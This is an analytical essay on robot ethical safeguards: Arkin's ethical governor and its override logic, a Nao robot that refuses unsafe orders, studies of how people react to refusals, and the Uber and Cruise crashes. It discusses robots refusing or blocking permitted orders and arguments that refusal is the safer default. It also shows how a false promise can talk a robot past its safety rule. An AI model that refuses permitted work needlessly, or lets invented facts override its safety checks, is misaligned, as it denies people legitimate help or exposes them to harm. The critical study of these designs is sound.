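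The certainty threshold helps only if the certainty values are right for the place where the robot is operating. Suppose the software classifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians correctly. If nine in ten of the people in view are combatants, fewer than 1% of those it labels as combatants are civilians. If only one in ten is a combatant, about a third of those it labels as combatants are civilians. The software is equally accurate in both places, but a certainty value that was correct in the first would be badly wrong in the second.

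This arithmetic supports a restriction Arkin proposed. He told Weng that such systems should be used only in narrow situations in high-intensity warfare between states, not in the circumstances typical of modern counter-insurgency, where fighters and civilians mix. He also said the group never tried to encode all the laws of war, only those relevant to a given situation. The restriction makes the assumption more plausible, but somebody has to enforce it, and the governor has no rule for detecting when the type of war has changed.

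### Two overrides

The human side of the design is a separate program, the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which a server verifies. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The program displays each obligation in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to tick a box for each. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

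During the mission, the operator can overrule the governor in either direction. Arkin described the negative override to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". One person can use it immediately from the console, without first reading an explanation.

The positive override is deliberately slow. Arkin and colleagues required coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. Their messages must be independent and arrive in the proper sequence, and neither may come from the platform that launches the robot. The advisor shows the operator every prohibition that the attack would violate, with the reasoning behind it and, on request, the relevant law. The operator must acknowledge and check off each violation separately. When the override takes effect, the system logs it and immediately notifies US military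 legal counsel and international authorities. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier rather than as autonomous, and the people who overrode the governor are fully responsible.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan included the positive override because Walzer accepts that leaders may break the laws of war in the face of "imminent catastrophe", but they generally advised against using it. They added that it might be wise to leave it out altogether, so that the system could err only on the side of not firing. Their caution seems right. A factory robot's enabling switch also overrides a safeguard, but the robot then has to move slowly, and the permission ends when the programmer's grip changes. The governor's positive override removes a rule without adding a physical limit. It relies on a second person, a set of tick boxes and the prospect of a legal review. The second person is the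 first one's boss, and people tend to stop reading tick boxes after they have ticked many of them.

The logic that combines the governor's verdict with the operator's override has a flaw too. The paper uses an exclusive OR, which means that switching on the override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Off | The robot cannot fire |
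| Refuse | On | The robot can fire |
| Permit | Off | The robot can fire |
| Permit | On | The robot cannot fire |

Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator presses the red button to stop it, which puts the system in the bottom row. The target then drives up to a hospital, and the governor, which keeps recomputing its verdict, changes to "refuse". If the override is still on, the system moves to the second row and the robot can fire, so the button press meant to stop the attack now permits a worse one. The two-key requirement would prevent this only if the software checked for it whenever the verdict changed, not just when somebody pressed a button. A safer design would use separate signals to stop and to permit an attack, with the stop signal always taking priority, as the emergency stop does in a factory cell.

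The group had only partly implemented the advisor when they reported on it. In their feasibility test, one of the experimenters played an untrained user, and the program displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions for two missions. Later experiments would have to test whether real operators follow the law more closely with the advisor than without it.

### A lock that tightens after mistakes

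A further component, the ethical adaptor, deals with attacks that turn out worse than the governor predicted. After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage and compares it with the forecast. If the damage was significantly greater, the adaptor increases a running total that the group called "guilt". They emphasised that this is only a number and that the robot feels nothing. The amount added is

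a × (β − θ),

where β is a weighted sum of casualties and excess damage, θ is a threshold fixed before the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the importance of the mission.

As the total rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons class by class, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot may not fire at all until people have reviewed the mission, although it can continue with tasks such as reconnaissance. This is useful because the checks described so far would approve the same mistake again and again. But Arkin and colleagues gave militarily important missions a lower value of a, so the same number of unexpected deaths adds less to the total on those missions. The weights were arbitrary placeholders. The operator may be able to override the lock by explicitly accepting responsibility and submitting to an external review.

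### The dispute over machine-enforced rules of war

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for any war crime, and it would be unjust to blame a commander for a machine's decision. The responsibility advisor was largely a reply to him. Arkin and colleagues held that responsibility becomes clear if people explicitly accept it at every step, from writing the rules to launching the mission, though they admitted that expecting this to solve every case would be naive. A signature establishes who agreed to take the blame, but not whether it is fair to blame that person for harm caused by a perception error that no amount of reading could have revealed.

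The philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised the related problem that operators cannot predict what a learning machine will do. Arkin's group replied by keeping neural networks out of the ethical components and ruling out any learning during a mission, so that people could inspect every rule beforehand. But the governor applies those rules to facts that may come from a learned vision system. In that case, the operator can read the prohibition on attacking hospitals but cannot easily tell when the robot will fail to recognize one.

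Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, attacked the governor metaphor because the designer or operator of a war robot has a conflict of interest that the owner of a steam engine did not. The engine's owner presumably wants the governor to work, because a runaway engine would destroy the owner's property. An army wants to win, but it also writes the rules of engagement, sets the certainty threshold and assigns the necessity level. Matthias concluded that the concept was misleading and dangerous. The two-key rule and the messages to lawyers do partly separate the person who wants to fire from the rule that forbids it. However, both keys are in the same chain of command, and only the notice to international authorities would go outside it.

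In November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. *Losing Humanity* argued, according to a summary on the campaign site Stop Killer Robots, that such weapons could not comply with the rules of distinction (attacking only combatants), proportionality and military necessity. The governor was an attempt to program these same rules. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war who usually agrees with Human Rights Watch on key issues, disagreed in a published legal reply.

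Arkin responded to calls for a ban by arguing that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also commit atrocities. A robot has no need to shoot in self-defence, so its designers can program it to put civilian lives above its own survival. Arkin claimed only that robots "may" ultimately reduce civilian casualties. The prototype had never identified a real target, so it could not support a stronger claim or the opposite claim that robots will never reduce casualties. Both sides were making forecasts about robots' perception and judgement.

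Other objections would remain even if the governor worked perfectly. *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* condemns the research itself as an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes developing autonomous weapons look legitimate. Human Rights Watch has argued that a machine violates human dignity when it reduces people to data points and kills them without being able to understand the value of a life. Better rules cannot answer this objection, because it concerns who or what applies them. Sparrow later conceded in *Robots and respect* that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he still thought it strong enough to justify a prohibition.

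Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), includes his survey for the project. In it, 56% of participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, and 69% thought robots would make it easier to start wars, but 59% believed that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical participant was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so unease in the wider population may well have been greater.

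The Army does not appear to have adopted the governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project, and he later told Weng that the system was never meant for use in the field.

### From vetoing force to calming an argument

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so that patients look blank and their caregivers misjudge what they feel. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed a robot that watches the patient and caregiver together and steps in when either person's dignity is at risk.

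The military governor decided only whether to permit a proposed attack. The new version must choose among several actions, so it uses if-then rules. Four of them, called prohibitions, respond to a patient who yells, uses foul language, interrupts or stays silent for too long. The other two, called obligations, require that the patient stay until the session ends and that everyone be safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes and reacts if the voice stays well above that level for a set time. It might then turn its head towards the patient, make a calming gesture and say "Let's calm down now."

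Several rules can apply at once, and here their order does affect the outcome. The robot can say only one thing at a time, so it takes its words from the rule with the highest priority and adds gestures from the others if they don't conflict. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules insisted that safety come first. If two rules have equal priority, the robot chooses one at random. It also records recent interventions and stops using those that have not worked.

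In the military version, prohibitions and obligations bind the robot, but in the clinical version they mostly bind the patient. Only the safety rule mentions the caregiver's situation, and none of the six rules responds to a caregiver who shouts, although they are meant to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver. The silence rule is also prone to false alarms because Parkinson's often makes the voice quieter. The reviewing expert noticed part of this problem and asked for changes so that the robot's remarks would not blame patients.

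The group had not tested the system with patients when they published the design. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes a follow-up in which they put the software on a humanoid robot, filmed staged interventions and interviewed people aged 60 or older about whether the robot had responded appropriately. Pettinati and Arkin (2018) continued the work in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* with a model that identifies problems between patient and caregiver and selects a response.

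Shim and Arkin's design has no equivalent of the two-key override, and it hardly needs one, because the robot can only talk and gesture. A patient who wants to leave early can ignore it and walk out.

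## The Tufts robot that refuses an order and says why

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) of Tufts University present a program that lets a robot refuse an order aloud and give its reason. They demonstrated it on a Nao, a small humanoid that can walk, sit and talk.

Most earlier robots that could refuse an order did so only when they didn't know how to carry it out or weren't able to. The more a robot can do, the fewer bad orders it will refuse on those grounds. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a later paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, gives the example of a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank for the floor. The robot is able to get one, so it leaves the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

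### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz started from theories of conversation, which separate understanding a request from agreeing to it. They listed five conditions that should hold before a robot agrees to do something:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do it.
2. **Capacity:** the robot is physically able to do it, both at this moment and in general.
3. **Goal priority and timing:** the robot can do it right now, given its other goals.
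4. **Social role and obligation:** the robot's role obliges it to do this.
5. **Normative permissibility:** doing it would not violate any principle the robot has to follow.

The fence example fails the fifth condition. To illustrate the fourth, Briggs and colleagues describe a care-home robot that follows a resident to her room when it should have stayed available in the common area. The resident may give the robot orders, but following her to her room is outside its current duties.

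### The order of the checks

The program makes four checks, in a different order from the list. The list looks like a rule cascade, and *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a hierarchical chain of tests.

| Check | What the robot says if it refuses |
|---|---|
| 1. Is this an order for me? | Nothing to refuse |
| 2. Do I know how to do it? | "Sorry, I do not know how to do that" |
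| 3. Should I adopt it as a goal? | A reason taken from the robot's beliefs, such as "But, it is unsafe" |
| 4. Did the goal fail? | The reason for the failure, or "Sorry, I cannot do that" if the program has none |

Check 3 covers both social role and permissibility. No check is dedicated to physical capacity, so the robot normally detects a physical problem at check 4, after it has adopted the goal and begun. Suppose a stranger tells a robot with a broken arm to lift a box. If the robot followed the order of the list, it would say that its arm is broken. Under the program, it would instead say that it has no obligation to the stranger. The robot refuses either way, but only the answer about the arm would prompt somebody to repair it.

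The robot says "Okay" only after all four checks, so it doesn't agree to an action and then immediately find that it can't do it. Finding out by trying is reasonable when the first step is switching on a sensor, but it would be a poor way to learn whether an arm can hold a pan of hot oil.

Priority plays only a small part in the program. Each goal carries a priority value, but in the demonstrations the robot never refuses an order because it is busy. Slavkovik and colleagues complain that the process ignores the robot's own schedule. This is a fair description of the demonstrations but not of the third condition.

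### Obligations, roles and the meaning of "unsafe"

Check 3 depends on one rule. A robot α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and does not have permission to leave φ undone:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here ⇒ means "implies". The obligation comes from the role of the person β who wants φ, and one suitable role is enough. Briggs and Scheutz gave two examples. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do anything that is not reserved for administrators:

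want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

An administrator can oblige it to do the reserved things:

want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

Taken literally, the administrator rule covers only reserved goals, so an administrator must also count as a supervisor to order the robot to sit down.

Permission to leave φ undone comes from a single principle in the demonstration: if φ is unsafe, nobody has to do it. A goal is unsafe if it could possibly harm any agent, including the robot itself. The program then needs further rules about which actions cause harm. The one for the edge of a table is, in slightly simplified form:

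noSupportAhead ∧ ¬exception ⇒ walking one metre forward may harm the robot

The safety principle doesn't mention roles, so an administrator has no more power than a supervisor to send the robot over the edge. Higher rank doesn't let a person override the robot's refusal.

The two halves of the goal rule have opposite defaults. If no role rule applies, the robot has no obligation and refuses, but if no harm rule applies, the action counts as safe and the order goes through. A Nao with only the table-edge rule would therefore treat stepping into a paddling pool as safe, even though the rule is meant to catch any action that "could possibly harm any agent". The ethical governor has the same weakness when a shrine is missing from its map.

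### Two refusals at the edge of a desk

In the main demonstration, the Nao is on an office desk. A person authorized to command it tells it to sit down and then to stand up, and each time the robot says "Okay" and obeys. The person then tells it to walk forward.

At this point, the robot has no belief about the edge. It knows how to walk, the speaker is its superior, and no rule against harm applies, so it adopts the goal. The walking script switches on the robot's sonar, which finds no surface ahead. The program marks the goal as failed and stores the beliefs that there is no support ahead and that this is why the goal failed. The robot says, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

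The person repeats the order. Because the robot now believes there is no support ahead, the harm rule applies and walking counts as unsafe. The program doesn't adopt the goal or start the walking script. The robot says, "But, it is unsafe."

The robot's two refusals come from different parts of the program. The first time, its safety reasoning had already let the order through, and a sonar check inside the walking script caught the hazard. If a programmer had left out that check, the safety reasoning would not have kept the robot on the desk. When the order was repeated, the robot refused because it remembered the edge, but that memory can go out of date. If somebody pushed a second desk against the first, the robot would have to drop its belief about the edge before it could accept the order, and Briggs and Scheutz do not describe what would make it do so.

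Then the person says, "I will catch you." The robot says "Okay" but stays where it is. It walks only when it hears "Walk forward" a third time. The program's flow chart includes a step that deletes the speaker's wish from the robot's beliefs, which may be why the person has to repeat the order. This resembles the factory rule that releasing an emergency stop must not restart the arm.

The promise works because the harm rule allows an exception. Once the program has recorded one, it can no longer infer that walking may harm the robot. The action therefore stops counting as unsafe, and the obligation to obey the supervisor is again enough for the robot to comply. The walking script presumably switches the sonar on again, and the desk still ends in the same place. The exception must somehow stop the sonar reading from making the goal fail, but Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how.

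### If nobody catches the robot

An operator who overrides the ethical governor overrules its verdict without changing it, whereas the person at the desk changes the robot's verdict by changing the facts behind it. Changing the facts has several advantages. The rule stays on, so the robot can still refuse if there is some other danger, and repeating the order more loudly achieves nothing. The robot also explains its refusal, so the person knows which fact would make a difference and doesn't have to guess, as they would after a bare "no".

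But a dishonest person can learn from the same explanation which fact to invent. The robot will walk off the desk even if the promise to catch it is false. "I will catch you" only states an intention, but the program treats it as a fact about what will happen. Even an honest speaker might fail to catch the robot because they are too slow or have a hand full.

If a fall would be 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the robot should walk only when it is more than 98% sure that someone will catch it. A stranger's spoken promise hardly justifies that much confidence.

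The roles limit who may give orders, but Briggs and Scheutz describe no limit on who may supply an exception. A visitor with no authority over the robot could make the promise, and a supervisor who trusted the robot's judgement could then repeat the order. Briggs and Scheutz also describe nothing that would cancel the exception if the speaker walked away. The enabling switch on a factory robot is much stricter, because someone must keep a hand on it the whole time.

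At the desk, a false promise would damage the robot. But the definition of "unsafe" covers harm to any agent, and an engineer could write a similar exception into a rule that protects people. For example, a robot might refuse to lower a crate because a worker is underneath, then accept somebody's assurance that he has moved. If the speaker were wrong, the crate could injure the worker.

In a better design, the robot would look again when it heard such a claim. It could check for hands below the edge or an empty floor under the crate, and let the exception expire after a few seconds. If it couldn't check, it could at least record who made the claim, much as the responsibility advisor records who accepted a mission.

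### How people react to a robot's refusal

The evidence that the program works is a few filmed demonstrations. Besides the table edge demonstration, Briggs and Scheutz showed the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing an order from a person without the necessary role. The demonstrations don't measure how often the program misses a hazard or wrongly refuses an order. Briggs and Scheutz called them proof of concept and said more systematic tests were needed, such as running many possible orders through the program in simulation. They had also hand-coded the rules for choosing an explanation, case by case.

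Later research has mostly examined how people respond to refusals, using robots that did not reason about the order. Briggs and colleagues review experiments in which people told a robot to knock over towers of coloured cans. The robot knocked down most of the towers without complaint, but it protested when told to destroy the red one, which it had just finished building when the participants met it. It eventually showed signs of distress, and after three repeated requests it gave in. Roughly one-third to one-half of participants ended the task before the robot gave in. The effect appeared with humanoid and non-humanoid robots, and with spoken and written protests.

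A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, and the tower of cans was not a hazard. The experiments show that a robot's protest can change what people do even when only its apparent feelings are at stake. This is mildly encouraging for a safety gate, but a robot that protests about cans could make people less attentive when it protests about a real danger.

The wording of a refusal matters too. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams showed 58 Americans videos online of a robot teaching two students the board game Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet has money in it. The robot responds with a tactful question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or with a rebuke that ends "It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and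 response and rated the robot's harshness from 0 to 100, where 50 meant just right.

People found the rebuke far too harsh for the request for a hint. The ratings were about 89,000 times more probable if the average differed from the ideal than if it matched. This was also the only combination that clearly made the robot less likeable. The evidence that the tactful question was too mild for the wallet request was much weaker, with a ratio of 2.7. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot should match its tone to the seriousness of the request and, if unsure, err on the gentle side.

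That advice helps make a robot likeable, but people still have to be able to recognise a gentle refusal as a refusal. Briggs and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a robot can have a bad influence on the speaker and on bystanders if it responds to an improper order with a clarifying question when it should refuse. They also report a repeat of the Battleship study with 118 participants, which varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person giving the order. Men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly, but liked a female-presenting robot less. Robots also came across as too polite when refusing a man. An engineer who tuned the wording only to such ratings would build these prejudices into the robot.

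Neither Battleship response offered the student an alternative. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) tested refusals that offer one. In one of their written scenarios, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot obeys, refuses and expresses worry, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. On seven-point scales, people rated the refusals with an alternative as the safest and most trustworthy, and the worried ones as the most empathic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 paper on how language models decline requests, cites similar findings that users consider brief denials more frustrating and less useful than refusals that inform or redirect them.

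Kuzmenko and Shvai then used the ratings to build a simulated human partner and trained robots to work with it. A hard rule that removed "comply" from the robot's options when the risk was high eliminated unsafe obedience. A method that only penalised harm during training made the robot more cautious but somewhat worse at its tasks. They also found that explaining a refusal helps to sustain trust, but this result partly reflects how they built the simulation. The equation for the simulated partner's trust includes a term for explained refusals, and they used the ratings to set its size.

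### When the operator should have no choice

The Tufts program judges one order at a time. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants robots to judge the plan behind the order as well. Her example is a guide robot whose blind handler asks for a left or right turn. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing the handler can't safely use, so the robot immediately proposes another route. To do this, it needs a standing goal (keep the handler safe), an understanding of the current request and a guess at the handler's plan. It checks the plan against the standing goal and the request and, if they conflict, suggests an alternative, asks a question or refuses. The guess is the weak point, because if the handler only wanted to reach a shop before the crossing, the robot would be objecting to a plan the handler never had.

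Slavkovik and colleagues concentrate on who should have the last word. Theirs is a position paper, without an implemented system. They divide the grounds for refusal into objective ones, such as an empty battery or an approaching car, normative ones based on law or ethics, and practical ones, as when another robot is already due to clean up the spill. A robot would check whether the order is feasible, safe, acceptable under its norms and efficient, in that order. Whether the user may override the refusal depends on the reason for it:

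| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must prove they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection is legal or ethical, the user and the robot must also debate the objection in a structured dialogue.

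The paper is inconsistent about danger to the user. In one example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go while a driver is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues first say the human should have no choice in such cases, but later argue that people should be able to override a refusal that protects only them. The two positions can be reconciled if the right to override depends on knowing the danger. A handler who says "go" without knowing about the car has not accepted the risk. The robot should stay put and explain why, and the car will probably have passed before it finishes.

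Their reason for protecting bystanders is that nearby workers can't consent to a risk that the operator chooses for them. This is a strong argument, but it also applies to cases where their table allows an override. In another of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. The recipients haven't consented either, yet the user could override the refusal by accepting liability, which a fraudster would readily do. An illegal U-turn can also endanger other drivers. The robot should therefore check whether anyone else could get hurt before it considers any other ground for refusal, and if someone could, the user should not be able to override the refusal.

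The Nao's fall would come under "unsafe for the machine", where the user may insist only in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues add that it matters who owns the machine. But "I will catch you" doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because the speaker is denying the danger rather than accepting it. A person who lied about catching the robot would escape both the emergency condition and the liability. If people must accept liability before overriding a robot's refusal, anyone who talks the robot out of refusing should have to accept it too.

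## Two driverless-car crashes in which the fallback failed

The Nao could refuse an order and stay where it was on the desk, but a car travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) can't, so its designers need a fallback for situations that its software cannot handle. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had the person in the driver's seat as its fallback. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023 had nobody at the wheel, and its fallback was an automatic manoeuvre that took the car out of traffic.

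### Five seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing a Volvo XC90 that it had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and published the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

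| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | No reaction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | No reaction |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | No reaction |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No reaction |
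| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency detected, hard braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

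The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software kept mispredicting where she would go. It based each prediction on an object's earlier positions and the usual goal for its class. Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. A pedestrian outside a crosswalk had no assigned goal either. The software could still have predicted that she would cross if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept tracking her, but it never did.

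Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself and already knew what the software needed to detect.

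### A gate that held back the brakes

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision. The command to brake hard then had to pass a gate. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could override the software at any time by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a knob.

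If the hazard was still there after the second had passed and braking could prevent the collision, the car braked up to its limits. If braking could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Uber's reason was that developmental software sometimes detects hazards that don't exist, and a car that brakes sharply for nothing can cause a crash. This was a real concern. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the count doesn't show how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

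Uber's gate blocked a command to brake and left the car travelling at 43 mph towards a person, so blocking the command was not the safe default here.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows how much the limits affected the impact speed. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from impact, and Tempe police determined that it could brake there at an average of 0.92 g. Full braking, allowing a quarter of a second for the brakes to take hold, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. Removing only the one-second pause would have reduced it to about 35 mph, because under the jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum.

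Uber later removed the pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With the old limit on deceleration, these changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

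The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and because the brake module had no rule for which command took priority if both systems sent one. This is the rule-order problem of a cascade, which the designers had avoided by removing one source of commands.

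Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should have priority.

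### What the operator knew, and when

With the automatic braking restricted in this way, Uber relied on the operator. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. The alert did not sound until one second after the software detected the emergency, 0.2 seconds before impact.

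That was too late for anyone to respond. In its analysis of the San Francisco crash, published by Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expected, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. These times are for people who are already driving. Someone who has handed the driving to a machine may also have to look up, work out what is happening and take hold of the wheel, so it would be unwise to plan for a faster response.

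About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. This single case suggests that even a warning 1.2 seconds before the crash, when the software detected the emergency, would have come too late for her to take over, so she had to be watching already to prevent it.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the woman about 74 metres ahead under working streetlights. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. That is long enough for a driver who expects a pedestrian to react, but slightly too short for one taken by surprise, who would probably still have hit her at a much lower speed. Uber's training included people stepping out away from crosswalks, so its operators should have been closer to the driver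 who expects a pedestrian.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Her last downward glance lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact, so it covered nearly all of the time the software was changing its labels. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show no interaction.

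### Why a good machine is hard to watch

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, typically because it rarely fails. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

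Research that the NTSB reviewed found complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, among other settings. People are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. This is a problem for designs that rely on a human fallback, because every improvement in the software gives the supervisor less reason to pay attention. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, enough for most people to learn that looking away usually has no consequences.

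Complacency doesn't fully explain why the operator was watching a television show, which was a deliberate breach of Uber's ban on phones. But the company had good reason to expect such breaches. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Cameras faced the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. The NTSB had also already investigated a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a driver relied too heavily on partial automation.

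Uber had further weakened the fallback in the autumn of 2017. Until then, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could put more cars on the road, and argued that the new tablet made recording simpler. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to record events, and had no colleague in the car to notice if they used a phone.

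When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put the second person back in the car. If the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. This was much better than occasionally checking old recordings, but the car still kept driving. Uber could have followed the principle of the enabling switch and made the car slow down whenever the operator stopped watching.

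### Pulling over with a person underneath

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the robotaxi.

She landed there 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The robotaxi began to brake and steer away half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but it faulted the software at this stage for not taking into account that a collision with the Nissan might throw her into the robotaxi's lane. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision.

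The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on. It dragged her about 6 metres and reached 7.7 mph.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule behind this movement. After a collision, the software either kept the car in place or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who or what was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over is a sensible default for many collisions and breakdowns because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. Engineers call the goal a minimal risk condition, a reasonably safe state for a vehicle that cannot complete its trip.

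However, the rule depended on facts the car had to establish within two seconds of the crash, and it got several of them wrong.

- **Where the car had hit her.** The software located the impact from the objects it had been tracking just before contact. The woman was lying on the ground, largely hidden from the lidar, the laser sensors used for this purpose. Only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, for which the response was to pull over, when a frontal one would have led to an emergency stop.
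- **Where the car was.** It was already in the outermost lane, so it had nowhere further to go. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.
- **Whether anyone was underneath.** The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

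Exponent found that the difficulty in recognising her as a pedestrian did not affect the response, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person. The designers had chosen a cautious default for what the car had hit, but not for where the person was. With a similar default for location, the software would have treated the person as being in the worst position, under or in front of the car, unless the sensors clearly showed otherwise.

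The design is questionable even when the software locates the impact correctly. It appears to have let the car move off after some side collisions with pedestrians, even though someone hit by the side of a car can also end up under a wheel.

### What finally stopped the car

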